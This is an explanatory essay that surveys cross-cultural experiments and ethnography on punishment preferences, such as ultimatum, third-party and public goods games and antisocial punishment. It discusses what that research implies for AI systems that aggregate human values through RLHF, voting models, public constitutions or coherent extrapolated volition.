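# Cross-cultural research on punishment preferences and what it implies for AI that aggregates human values

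## Punishment preferences and AI systems built from many people's values

A punishment preference is a person's willingness to see someone suffer a harm or loss for what they did, including what kind and how much. People everywhere have such preferences, but societies differ over whom to punish, how, and how severely. These differences matter for AI because several proposals would base an AI system's conduct on what large numbers of people want. Such a value-aggregating AI combines people's judgments or preferences into one decision using an aggregation rule, such as a mean, a median, a vote or a bargain. How would an AI that acted on humanity's combined preferences treat someone who had done wrong?

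Punishment preferences are awkward to aggregate. Much of what people want concerns their own lives, and an AI can often give different people different things. But a punishment preference is an external preference, meaning one about how somebody else fares. That person usually wants the opposite, and their preferences are being aggregated too.

### What punishment is for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) describes legal punishment as treatment that a body claiming authority imposes on a supposed offender for a supposed crime, intended both to burden him and to condemn what he did. Taxes also burden people, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* points out that a government would collect the same money painlessly if it could, whereas a punishment that burdened nobody would fail as punishment. A parking ticket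 burdens the driver without expressing much condemnation. Outside the law, people punish by shunning, scolding or withdrawing help.

People have long disagreed about what the burden of punishment is for, and sentencing for burglary shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose an English court convicts a man of burgling a house, and he has one earlier conviction for the same crime. *Domestic Burglary* (Wolcke, 2025) gives a guideline range from a community order, served outside prison, to six years in prison, with a legal maximum of fourteen years. A third conviction would bring a minimum of three years. The *Sentencing Act 2020* (2020) requires the judge to consider five purposes, which it does not rank: punishment, the reduction of crime (including by deterrence), reform and rehabilitation, protection of the public, and reparation.

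A retributivist judge asks what the burglar deserves. Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that this suffering is good in itself, whatever its effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), retributivists also hold that nobody may punish people who don't deserve it, or punish anyone more than is proportionate to the wrong. So the judge considers what the burglar took, how far he planned it, and whether a family was asleep upstairs, but not how the sentence will affect next year's burglary figures.

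Deterrence aims to prevent future wrongs by attaching penalties to them. The Sentencing Advisory Council's *Sentencing Purposes*, which explains the law of the Australian state of Victoria, distinguishes specific deterrence, aimed at the offender, from general deterrence, aimed at everyone else. Here the judge needs to know how burglars respond to threats. If a well-publicised six-year term would put off many others, deterrence supports six years even for a small theft. If local burglars never hear about sentences, the extra years would not deter them. Critics often object that the same reasoning would justify punishing an innocent man whenever the public believed him guilty. Defenders reply that the benefits of doing so would almost never outweigh the harms in practice, and critics answer that its wrongness should not depend on that calculation.

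Incapacitation means making it impossible or difficult for this particular person to reoffend, so the sentence depends on the predicted risk that they will. A restless 22-year-old might get a longer sentence than a 50-year-old with bad knees who did the same thing. Rehabilitation addresses the cause of the offending. If the man steals to buy heroin, the judge orders drug treatment. This would probably be in the community, because from 22 March 2026 courts must presume that they will suspend any prison term of twelve months or less, according to the Sentencing Council, which writes the guidelines for English courts.

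Restoration would have the burglar and the householder meet with a mediator to agree on how the burglar can make amends. Many of its advocates offer it as a replacement for punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that the two are so separate, because repairing the wrong, and not just the broken window, seems to require the burglar to acknowledge it and make an apologetic reparation. Some defenders of punishment want a sentence to achieve the same thing.

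People can hold several of these aims at once. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the question of why a society should punish at all from the questions of whom it may punish and how much. One common combination is to punish to prevent crime, but never more than the offender deserves. Philosophers call this limit negative retributivism, to distinguish it from positive retributivism, the view that desert is itself a reason to punish.

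All this makes a preferred sentence length hard to interpret on its own. One person may say "four years" because the burglar deserves it, and another because she expects him to keep burgling until he is thirty. Their answers match here but could differ in other cases. In a thought experiment from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illness has left a convicted rapist unable to commit another violent crime. The judge could secretly send him to a tropical island and release footage of him in prison clothes so that everyone else believes he is suffering. He no longer needs to be incapacitated, and the deception would still deter others. Many people nevertheless find the sentence unjust, and their reaction is hard to explain except as a wish for deserved suffering. An AI that had recorded only "four years" from each respondent could not tell which of them would object to the island.

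### Four ways to combine people's values

The most widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to predict which answer raters will prefer, and the developers then train the first model to produce answers that score well. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the assumption about human choice on which the method usually rests:

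P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The chance that a person chooses option c rises with the value U that the person expects from it. The number β measures how reliably people pick the option they value more. When β is zero, they choose at random, and when it is large, they almost never pick the option they value less.

Suppose raters compare an answer that tells the burgled householder to press for prison with one that suggests mediation, and 70% pick prison. With β at 1, the formula gives the prison answer a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The lead would be the same whether every rater wavered but leaned slightly towards prison, or seven in ten were certain and the other three were appalled, so a single score cannot distinguish those two populations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly object that the usual techniques pool people's comparisons as though their values did not conflict. They add that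 the techniques treat a judgment about one norm as an overall preference. Some raters may have picked the prison answer because it was better written.

Another design fits a separate model to each participant's judgments of a set of cases, and the models then vote on new cases. Researchers have built small systems of this kind. Here the aggregation rule is explicit, and it determines how much influence the three in ten have. A majority vote on prison overrides them, while averaging everyone's preferred sentence lets them shorten it. The design is weakest on cases that nobody judged, since a person's views on fraud, for example, may have to be extrapolated from their views on shoplifting.

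Developers can also ask the public for principles instead of verdicts, and AI companies have tried this too. People propose short statements about how an AI should behave and vote on one another's proposals. The developers turn the popular ones into a written list and train the model to follow it. Unlike a reward model, the list is easy to read and criticise. But voting favours broadly worded principles. Both the supporter of six years and the supporter of mediation could vote for "Treat people who have done wrong fairly", and the model would still need another way to decide the burglar's case.

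The most ambitious proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) put it forward in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as a goal for a superintelligent machine. He summarised it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up farther together and were more the people we wished to be, counting only the wishes that converge. Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, later restated the idea more plainly in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. The AI would do what people now living would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, and had full self-knowledge and better self-control. It would do this only to the extent that most of them would then want the same things.

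The proposal rests on a distinction between a decision and a volition. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is A and his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is B. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he must stop Steve from hurting people. In fact, Fred simply hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if he felt less hatred, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is no part of Fred's volition. An Arbital article describes a similar case, in which a person wants revenge on a rival family but could be talked out of it by a long conversation about what revenge does to civilisations. Both examples end in mercy because they were constructed that way, and how often real people would move toward mercy is an empirical question. If Fred had thought about it for years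 and still believed that murderers deserve to die, he would keep that belief through the same procedure.

In Yudkowsky's account of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%, and blocking an outcome should take less agreement than bringing one about. He added in the same essay that these rules might not belong in the starting design. Under these rules, a CEV would more readily rule out a cruel penalty than choose a sentence for a burglar. According to Arbital, the AI should leave a matter alone where people's wishes fail to converge, as it would with pizza toppings. That works less well for punishment, because people can choose their own toppings, but if the AI doesn't intervene in the burglar's case, whoever already has power over him would still decide his punishment.

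The design also contains no list of rights. Yudkowsky considered a case in which only 20% of people would be kind even after extrapolation, and called it "a real possibility" that the other 80% would disenfranchise them. He declined to write in protections because he thought programmers who fix the outcome in advance have taken over the world themselves. The most he allowed was a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the result and can switch the machine off. Some later versions replace coherence with bargaining among the extrapolated people, which has its own problems. Nobody knows how to build any version, and Arbital advises against attempting it with a first advanced AI.

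### Where such a system would meet wrongdoers

AI systems already deal with people who have done wrong, though few deliberately take their standards from the public. As of December 2026, the settings range from everyday to hypothetical.

- Advice to an angry user is routine. Someone whose flatmate has stolen from him asks a chatbot how to get even, and the chatbot can help, refuse, or steer him towards the police or a conversation. RLHF shapes many of these replies. The user may want retribution or revenge, which the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished partly by the pleasure that revenge takes in another's suffering, and a short message seldom makes clear which.
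- Content moderation is also routine. Platforms use AI to remove posts and suspend accounts, so that software hands out a great many small penalties, some with no person looking at the individual case.
- Sentencing support exists in a limited form. Some courts in the United States consult software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Those scores come from the records of past offenders, so they bear on incapacitation and have nothing to say about desert. A tool that recommended the sentence the public thought right would be a different kind of instrument.
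- Enforcement by AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, exists in narrow forms such as software that freezes a payment or locks an account on suspicion of fraud. Agents with a general power to investigate breaches of rules and penalise the culprits are still mostly a prospect.
- Decisions by a very powerful future system, the case for which Yudkowsky designed CEV, remain hypothetical.

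A public quarrel broke out in November 2026 over how much authority that last kind of system should have. That month, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic favoured handing certain decisions to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

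### Paying, saying and reflecting

The designers have to decide what counts as evidence of a punishment preference. One kind of evidence is what people give up to punish others, as when a player in an experiment gives up a dollar of her own so that someone who cheated loses three. Economists call this a revealed preference. Its merit is that she paid for it, but it does not show why. She may have wanted the cheat to suffer, to behave better next time, or merely to end up with no more than she had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more general result, by Armstrong and Mindermann, that observing behaviour and favouring simple explanations are not enough to rule out even the absurd hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own preferences.

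A stated attitude is what someone says is appropriate, such as five years in prison for burglary or the death penalty for murder. Surveys can ask thousands of people about crimes that no experimenter could stage. But respondents give up nothing by answering, and their answers depend on the wording of the question and on which burglar they picture. The ratings used in RLHF are also stated attitudes, since a rater who prefers the harsher answer does not have to fund or undergo the punishment.

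A reflective judgment is the view a person would hold after learning the relevant facts, hearing the arguments and making that view consistent with their other convictions. The island case is a small exercise in this kind of reflection. Someone who recoils from the lenient sentence can ask whether the reaction comes from a sense of justice or, as Nietzsche suspected of such feelings, from resentment and cruelty. CEV would use only reflective judgments. No one can observe fully reflective judgments, and a researcher who gives people a day of evidence and discussion gets only part of the way there.

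Knowing exactly what everyone would want after reflection would not settle whether an AI ought to act on it. Yudkowsky wrote that a coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) "has no moral authority" and that he felt no duty to change his opinions to match one. He added that he would decline to help people get some things even if their extrapolated wishes agreed on them, and that he thought it proper for a CEV to decline too.

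## Economic games: who pays to punish selfish and cooperative people

Economic games measure how much real money people will give up to punish someone. Economists call this altruistic punishment when the target acted selfishly and the punisher can expect no material gain. Much of the evidence on how it varies between societies comes from two experiments, one largely among foragers, herders and villagers, and the other among students in 16 cities. In both, some people in every place paid to punish selfishness. People in some places also punished generosity, and researchers had mostly neglected this kind of punishment.

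### Fifteen populations and a day's wage

For *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), Henrich, McElreath and colleagues recruited 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents. They included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya, Tsimane villagers who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, and wage workers in Accra. Residents of Missouri and students at Emory University served as American comparisons. The stake in each game was one day's local wage.

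In the ultimatum game, player 1 offers player 2 a share of a stake worth a day's wage, in steps of 10%. Before hearing the offer, player 2 commits to which offers she will accept. If the actual offer is one of these, they split the money that way, and otherwise both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. A player 2 who rejects 10% gives up a tenth of a day's wage to deprive player 1 of nine tenths. This is second-party punishment, meaning punishment by the victim.

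The third-party punishment game adds an onlooker, player 3, whom nobody has harmed. Suppose player 1 has $100, gives $10 to player 2, who has no say, and keeps $90. Player 3 has a separate $50 and can pay $10 of it to take $30 from player 1. If player 3 does nothing, the three go home with $90, $10 and $50. If player 3 punishes, they go home with $60, $10 and $40, so punishment doesn't help player 2. Player 3 decides whether to punish each possible gift before learning the actual one.

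In every population, more people punished as offers fell from half the stake towards nothing, but the level of punishment varied widely. When player 1 gave nothing, two-thirds of third parties overall were willing to pay to punish. In two Kenyan farming peoples, the Maragoli and the Gusii, more than nine in ten were willing, but only about 28% of Hadza and Tsimane players were. The ultimatum game produced a similar spread. Overall, 56.5% of players refused an offer of 10%, the lowest offer that costs anything to refuse. Fewer than 15% refused it in five populations, including the Tsimane and the Samburu, and more than 60% refused it in four others. A selfish player 1 who knew these figures would have earned the most by offering 10% in eight populations and an even split in two.

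People in six of the 14 non-student populations also rejected offers of more than half the stake, and did so more often as the offers grew. In two populations, at least half the players refused an offer of the entire stake. Other researchers have found the same pattern in Russia and China, and Henrich and colleagues argue that confusion is unlikely to explain it. It is less clear whether these rejections are punishment. Refusing an offer of 80% costs the giver the 20% he meant to keep, but refusing 100% costs him nothing because he had kept nothing for himself. Some players may have distrusted a large gift from a stranger, or not wanted to owe anyone for it.

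Henrich and colleagues measured the lowest offer each person would leave unpunished, and found that differences between population averages accounted for 34.4% of the variation in the ultimatum game and 38.2% in the third-party game. For the highest acceptable offer, the figure was 17%. Age, sex, schooling, income, wealth and household size could not account for most of the gap between populations. Where a person lives has a large effect, but Otto (2026), writing in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*, goes too far in describing the variability in such experiments as predominantly explained by cultural background. More than 60% of the variation in these games was among people of the same population, though some of that is surely noise. Knowing that a man is Maragoli would improve a guess about whether he would pay to punish, but an AI that gave each society a single punishment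 preference would misdescribe many of its members.

The same populations played a dictator game, in which player 1 alone decides how much to hand over. Populations that punished more as third parties also gave more. A punishment threshold ten percentage points higher was associated with gifts larger by about two to three percent of the stake, depending on the statistical model. Henrich and colleagues see this as consistent with theories in which generosity and the willingness to enforce it evolve together within a culture. The comparison included at most 13 populations, so the size of the link is uncertain. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people in punitive societies are simply less kind.

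### One round of a public goods game

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) studied what happens when people can punish one another repeatedly. They recruited 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities to play a public goods game. The game models situations such as paying taxes, where everyone does well if everyone contributes, but each person does better by free riding, or leaving the others to contribute. The students played anonymously on computers, in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds.

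At the start of a round, each member receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so it produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to the contributor. Each member ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes.

Suppose three members contribute all 20 tokens and the fourth contributes nothing. The project holds 60 tokens and pays each member 0.4 × 60 = 24. The contributors have 24 each, and the free rider, who kept his 20, has 44. Everyone then sees what the others contributed and can assign up to 10 deduction points to each of them. A point costs the punisher one token and the target three. If each contributor assigns the free rider 3 points, the contributors finish with 21 tokens each. The free rider receives 9 points, loses 27 tokens and finishes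 with 17.

He would have earned 32 by contributing like the rest, so free riding left him worse off. The punishment also reduced the group's total from 116 tokens to 80, which is what it would have held if nobody had contributed. Any benefit comes later. If the free rider contributes fully in the next round, each contributor will earn 32 instead of 24 and more than recover the 3 tokens spent on punishment. Punishment in a repeated game can therefore be profitable, and some of what looks altruistic may not be.

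The free rider can punish too. If he assigns 3 points to one of the contributors, he pays 3 tokens and she loses 9. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment, which they define as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher.

The students punished free riders fairly similarly from city to city. In Boston, they spent an average of 2.74 tokens on punishing a member who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had, and 0.96 on one who had contributed up to 10 less. After allowing for the size of the shortfall, the round and the students' backgrounds, Herrmann and colleagues found that cities differed only weakly in how they punished free riders (P = 0.059). If the cities were really alike, chance would produce differences at least this large about 6% of the time.

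Antisocial punishment varied far more across cities (p < 0.001). It was lowest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and highest in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, students punished people who had matched or exceeded their own contribution as harshly as they punished free riders. Antisocial punishment was rare mainly in the cities where researchers had done most of the earlier work on altruistic punishment.

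A p-value of 0.059 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so it doesn't establish that the 16 cities agree about free riders. Still, pooling these students' decisions about free riders would combine broadly similar behaviour, while pooling their decisions about antisocial punishment would average students who almost never punished contributors with students who routinely did.

### Revenge, civic norms and the rule of law

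A student who has just lost 27 tokens to punishment may want to retaliate. The software didn't tell him who had punished him, but he could guess that it was contributors, since they are most likely to punish a free rider. Herrmann and colleagues found that, across the whole sample, students who received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next, after controlling for what everyone had contributed. The link was strong in seven cities, weak in two, and too small to distinguish from chance in the other seven. Revenge probably explains some of the antisocial punishment in most cities, but it may not explain all of it.

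To explain why some cities had so much more antisocial punishment than others, Herrmann and colleagues looked at two measures of the countries the cities were in. The first was the strength of norms of civic cooperation, taken from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey that asks people how far they think tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging are justified. Firmer condemnation counts as stronger norms. The second was an index of the rule of law, based on evidence about the police, the courts, the enforcement of contracts and the likelihood of crime.

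Antisocial punishment was heavier where civic norms were weaker and where the rule of law was weaker. Both links held when the analysis included both measures. Punishment of free riders was harsher where civic norms were stronger, but it had no detectable link to the rule of law. The suggested explanation is that people who trust the police and the courts learn to shun revenge, while people who don't trust them have more reason to take it themselves. Civic norms may also affect how it feels to be punished. A student who loses tokens for free riding may feel ashamed where most people condemn fare dodging, but may just feel attacked elsewhere.

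This is plausible, but it rests on correlations across a small number of countries that differ in many other ways. For example, antisocial punishment also correlated with a measure of how individualistic or collectivist a country is. The analysis also treated each group of four students as an independent observation, although every group in a country shared the same national scores. That probably makes the links look more certain than they are.

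Herrmann and colleagues list several other possible motives. Each punishment point costs the target three times what it costs the punisher, so someone who only wants to finish ahead of the others can punish anyone. Low contributors may resent a "do-gooder" who makes them look bad. Students from societies where people cooperate mainly within close networks may regard their three anonymous group members as outsiders. Some antisocial punishment may be well meant. If two members each contribute 10 tokens and one fines the other to push him towards 20, the fine counts as antisocial under the definition.

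An AI that is supposed to respect people's values has much more reason to act on some of these motives than on others, but it cannot identify them from the deductions alone. Wanting a half-hearted partner to do more is a cooperative aim, while wanting a generous partner to have less because he is generous is an external preference of a kind that many people would give no weight.

### What happened to cooperation

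Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, for ten of the cities that Herrmann and colleagues studied, ordered from least to most antisocial punishment.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
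| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston. The option to punish nearly doubled contributions in Boston but did not raise them in Muscat. Across all 16 cities, it raised contributions in 11, at least weakly, and made no significant difference in five. Earlier experiments of this design in the United States and western Europe had always found an increase.

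Students in cities with more antisocial punishment contributed much less in the rounds with punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Free riders there also responded less to being fined. One likely reason is that raising a contribution offers little protection if contributors get fined as well. But low contributions may also be partly a cause of antisocial punishment, because students in these cities contributed less even in the first round with punishment, before anyone had been fined. After adjusting for the city and a group's starting level of contributions, each extra point of average antisocial punishment in a group still went with about 1.3 fewer tokens contributed per member, and each extra point of punishment for free riders went with about 0.5 more.

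Higher contributions don't guarantee that people end up better off, as the worked round shows. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the game across 360 versions with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on what players took home ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. Punishment was more effective in longer games, for instance, but how much more depended on whether the players could communicate. Anyone who wants an AI to punish free riders because people are willing to pay for it would still have to check, case by case, whether the punishment leaves those people better off.

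### How solid the differences between cities are

The definition of antisocial punishment compares the target's contribution with the punisher's. Someone who contributes 2 tokens and fines someone who contributed 3 therefore counts as an antisocial punisher, even though the target was also free riding by most standards. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, reanalyzed the data from the 16 cities to ask the simpler question of whether people who contributed more received more or less punishment.

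People who contributed more were punished less in every city except Riyadh and Muscat, where there was no significant relationship. Each additional token contributed generally went with 0.05 to 0.10 tokens less punishment. Even players who had contributed nothing punished other free riders more often than they punished full contributors, and in many cities free riders were as willing to punish as anyone else. Andrews presents this as a refinement of the original findings, not a rebuttal, and mentions a reanalysis by Fu and Putterman that counted punishment of people who gave more than their group's average and reached results similar to the original ones. Antisocial punishment is real on any of these measures, but outside Riyadh and Muscat it coexisted with a general tendency to punish people less when they gave more.

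A more serious challenge comes from removing the later rounds. *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies* (Weber, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) compared students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey in a public goods game with a single round of punishment, so nobody could take revenge later or train a free rider to behave better. The four groups punished in similar ways. An earlier, fuller version, *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies* (Weber, Beranek and colleagues, 2021), reports that antisocial punishment was close to zero in Morocco and Turkey and slightly higher in the United States and Britain. Two of the four universities were in Nottingham and Istanbul, where the ten-round game had produced very different amounts of antisocial punishment.

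The American and British students expected higher contributions from their partners and more punishment for free riders than the Moroccan and Turkish students did, and they overestimated how much punishment there would be. When punishment became possible, average contributions rose from 7.1 to 8.1 tokens in the American sample and from 7.9 to 10.4 in the British one, but did not change significantly in the Moroccan or Turkish ones. Similar punishment had different effects, probably because people expected different amounts of it.

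Weber and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive the differences in cooperation more than preferences do. In the game with punishment, predicted contributions in Morocco and Turkey were lower by 39% of the overall average. Beliefs accounted for 15 of those percentage points and willingness to cooperate for 2, which supports their conclusion, but the remaining 22 were unexplained. The samples were also small, with 360 students in the main analysis, and each punishment point removed only two tokens from the target instead of three. Earlier single-round experiments by Gächter and Herrmann found antisocial punishment in Russia and hardly any in Switzerland, so repeated play can't fully explain antisocial punishment.

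If beliefs do explain much of the difference, that affects how an AI should treat it. A designer might want the AI to represent people's preferences about wrongdoers, but an expectation about what strangers will do can be wrong, and combining it with other people's expectations would not make it a value.

Evidence from a direct test counts against conformity, one of the proposed motives. If conformity drives punishment, people should punish whatever behaviour is unusual, including cooperation where most people are selfish. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-person game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In the first experiment, 544 people played each trial with a new partner, simulated by a computer program, and could then pay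 to reduce that partner's earnings. The share of partners who cooperated was 60% for some participants and 40% for others. Participants knew from the instructions which behaviour to expect from most partners.

Cooperators punished defectors more when cooperation was the norm, as the conformity view predicts. But defectors in a mostly selfish population were much less likely to punish a cooperator than cooperators in a mostly cooperative population were to punish a defector. Defectors also punished cooperators more when cooperators were in the majority, the opposite of what the conformity view predicts. This fits better with defectors resenting people who make them feel pressured to behave well. The experiment didn't compare societies, so conformity could still matter more in some of them.

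Antisocial punishment also seems to depend on a person's state of mind. In *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) had 256 students in Nanjing memorise a number before playing a ten-round game in pairs, changing partners each round. Some played with punishment and some without. Where punishment was possible, students remembering an eight-digit number punished antisocially in an average of 2.6 rounds, compared with 1.0 for those remembering a three-digit number. They punished free riders in 1.9 rounds compared with 1.5, a difference that could be due to chance. *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity* (2024) reports a somewhat different pattern, in which people who had exercised self-control for a long time punished free riders less and punished spitefully more, but punished about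 the same amount in total.

Neither experiment explains why cities differ. But they suggest that people who fine a contributor are often acting without a settled view they would defend, and may be acting on impulse. If so, a designer who wanted the AI to follow people's reflective judgments would have reason to discount these fines, though nobody has tested whether the antisocial punishers in Muscat or Athens would disown what they did.

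### Children in six countries

If children in very different societies already punish unfairness, that would suggest the shared part of punishment doesn't depend on growing up under one set of institutions. McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025), in *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, tested 535 children aged 5 to 15 in Canada, India, Peru, Uganda, the United States and Vanuatu. The experimenter described two absent children, one of whom had divided six rewards between them. In half the trials the divider had split the rewards equally, and in the other half he had kept all six. Each participant could accept the division or cancel it, which left both absent children with nothing. Some participants had to give up one of their own candies to cancel, while others could do it for free.

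Children in all six countries cancelled selfish divisions more often than equal ones, but the size of the difference varied widely. In Canada, the estimated odds of punishing a selfish division were about 50 times the odds of punishing an equal one. In Uganda, they were less than twice as high. The difference was larger among older children than younger ones in Canada, India, Peru and the United States. In Vanuatu it was smaller among older children, but the children there came from two places, urban Efate and rural Tanna, whose results were so different that a national average describes neither well.

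The price of punishing had no consistent effect across countries. Canadian and American children punished more when it was free, as an economist would expect. Ugandan children were more willing to punish selfishness when they had to pay to do so, which McAuliffe and colleagues call surprising. This complicates using the price a person will pay as a common scale for how much that person cares. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the researchers did not preregister their analysis or assign children to the two conditions entirely at random.

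McAuliffe and colleagues also describe earlier work by House and colleagues with children in five countries. Some children heard that selfishness was bad and that punishing it was good. Others heard that equal sharing was bad and that punishing it was good. Both messages influenced the children, but they took up the one against selfishness more readily, which fits what the adults did in the 16 cities. Teaching can shift whom people punish, but it seems easier to teach them to punish selfish people than generous ones.

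### What a game can stand in for

The comparison of 16 cities deliberately used only undergraduates, because it is easier to attribute a difference to the city when participants are similar in age and class. The results therefore describe a young, educated, fairly well-off part of each population. Henrich and colleagues left their own student sample out of the comparisons between societies because people's behaviour in such games keeps changing until their mid-twenties. The students in the 16 cities may therefore play differently from older adults in the same cities.

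Low stakes are a fair criticism of only some of these experiments. In the experiment on conformity, a point was worth one euro cent, so a participant could impose the maximum penalty for three cents, which shows a mild inclination to punish at best. In the third-party game with 15 populations, punishing cost a tenth of a day's wage. That is a real sacrifice, though much smaller than the risk of confronting a thief or the expense of a prison.

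Some players may not have understood the game. Henrich and colleagues taught each person individually and let them play only after they had answered at least two test questions in a row correctly. Their results among the Au of Papua New Guinea, the Hadza and the Tsimane were also much the same as those of earlier studies, which would be unlikely if players had made random mistakes. Confusion is harder to rule out as an explanation for antisocial punishment. A confused student would punish others regardless of what they contributed, which is roughly the pattern in Riyadh and Muscat, and the experiment in Nanjing shows that distraction alone can increase antisocial punishment. Still, confusion doesn't explain why students punished more after someone had punished them.

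Anonymity in economic games removes the fear of retaliation and the hope of a good reputation, so any remaining punishment is more likely to reflect what the punisher wants. But it also removes nearly all the social context of punishment in ordinary life, where people usually know the offender, expect to meet him again and have relatives who will take sides.

The philosopher of economics Francesco Guala (2012) argues in *Reciprocity, weak or strong?* that there is no evidence that costly punishment enforces cooperation in the small egalitarian societies that anthropologists study. He adds that historians find people solve cooperation problems through institutions that coordinate punishment, make it less burdensome and give people longer relationships to protect. In an earlier version, Guala (2010) accepted that costly punishment raises cooperation in the laboratory, but disputed that the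 experiments show how people sustain cooperation outside it.

Defenders of the wider reading can reply that an effective threat seldom has to be carried out. Once Boston's students were contributing 90% of their tokens, there was little left to punish, and someone who watched only the last few rounds might have concluded that punishment played no part. We therefore shouldn't infer too much from the rarity of punishment. But the theory is hard to test if both frequent and infrequent punishment count in its favour. It would help to have evidence that individuals do sometimes impose costly punishment on people who break the rules. Molho, De Petrillo and colleagues describe the role of punishment in field settings as still debated in *Cross-Societal Variation in Norm Enforcement Systems*, a review of 28 comparative studies.

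A second reply is that behaviour in games predicts some things outside them. Weber and colleagues cite work by Rustagi and colleagues in Ethiopia, where forests were healthier in communities with more people who cooperated in a game if others did. However, that result concerns cooperation rather than punishment.

Guala's objection matters less for aggregating values than for theories of how human cooperation evolved. A player who pays to punish a selfish stranger has expressed a preference, whether or not such punishment sustains cooperation in real societies. But in most of the games, a player who disapproves can only take away money or do nothing. Outside the laboratory, she could complain to a friend, mock the offender, refuse to work with him again or report him to someone in authority, and many of the people who paid in the experiments might have preferred one of those.

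## Ethnography and everyday norms: what form punishment takes

Anthropologists report that people in nearly every society punish on behalf of others, but the punishments range from mockery to execution, and the right to punish may belong to a court, a camp or the victim's relatives. Surveys about minor everyday offences also find that people in different countries disagree about how to punish them.

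### Who punishes, and on whose behalf

Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues (2026), in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, searched a digital archive of ethnographies in which every paragraph is tagged by subject. Their sample covers 60 well-documented, largely nonindustrial societies, each picked at random from a different region of the world. A search on 13 subjects, such as property offences and the execution of justice, returned 15,380 paragraphs. Trained coders read random subsets of these, and the analysis used the 3,961 paragraphs that at least two coders had read independently.

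Coders treated punishment as any action that left an offender worse off, from ridicule to execution. They noted whether the victim or someone else had punished the offender and, if someone else had, whether that person acted for a relative, for a friend or ally, or for the community at large. A kind of punishment counted as present in a society if at least two paragraphs described it and two coders agreed about each paragraph.

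By this test, third-party punishment was present in about 94% of the societies and second-party punishment in about 67%. Among societies with third-party punishment, about 93% had punishment on behalf of the community, 39% on behalf of kin and 9% on behalf of friends or allies. Communities can punish without a court. Among the Mbuti of the Congo Basin, the whole camp ridicules or shuns an offender, and among the Copper Inuit of the North American Arctic, people chose an avenger after a killing. In a preliminary count of 1,176 texts about community punishment, 38% described formal institutions, 27% described punishment without them, and the rest were mixed or unclear.

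These results count against the view that third parties rarely punish in small societies. They do less to weaken Guala's objection to the economic games, because most of the punishment in these texts had a group's approval, which is closer to the coordinated enforcement he describes than to a lone player paying to fine a stranger. Garfield and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell from their data what punishers wanted or whether they lost anything by punishing.

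Who punishes depends partly on how a society is organised. Kinship intensity measures how far extended families structure social and economic life. In societies one standard deviation higher on this measure, the odds that a coder found punishment on behalf of kin were about 30% higher. Social differentiation covers features such as writing, money, specialised work and political hierarchy. In societies one standard deviation higher on that measure, the odds of finding community punishment were about 20% higher, and the odds of finding punishment by victims were about 27% lower. The link between differentiation and less punishment by victims is the best supported of the three, since the 90% ranges for the other two include no effect.

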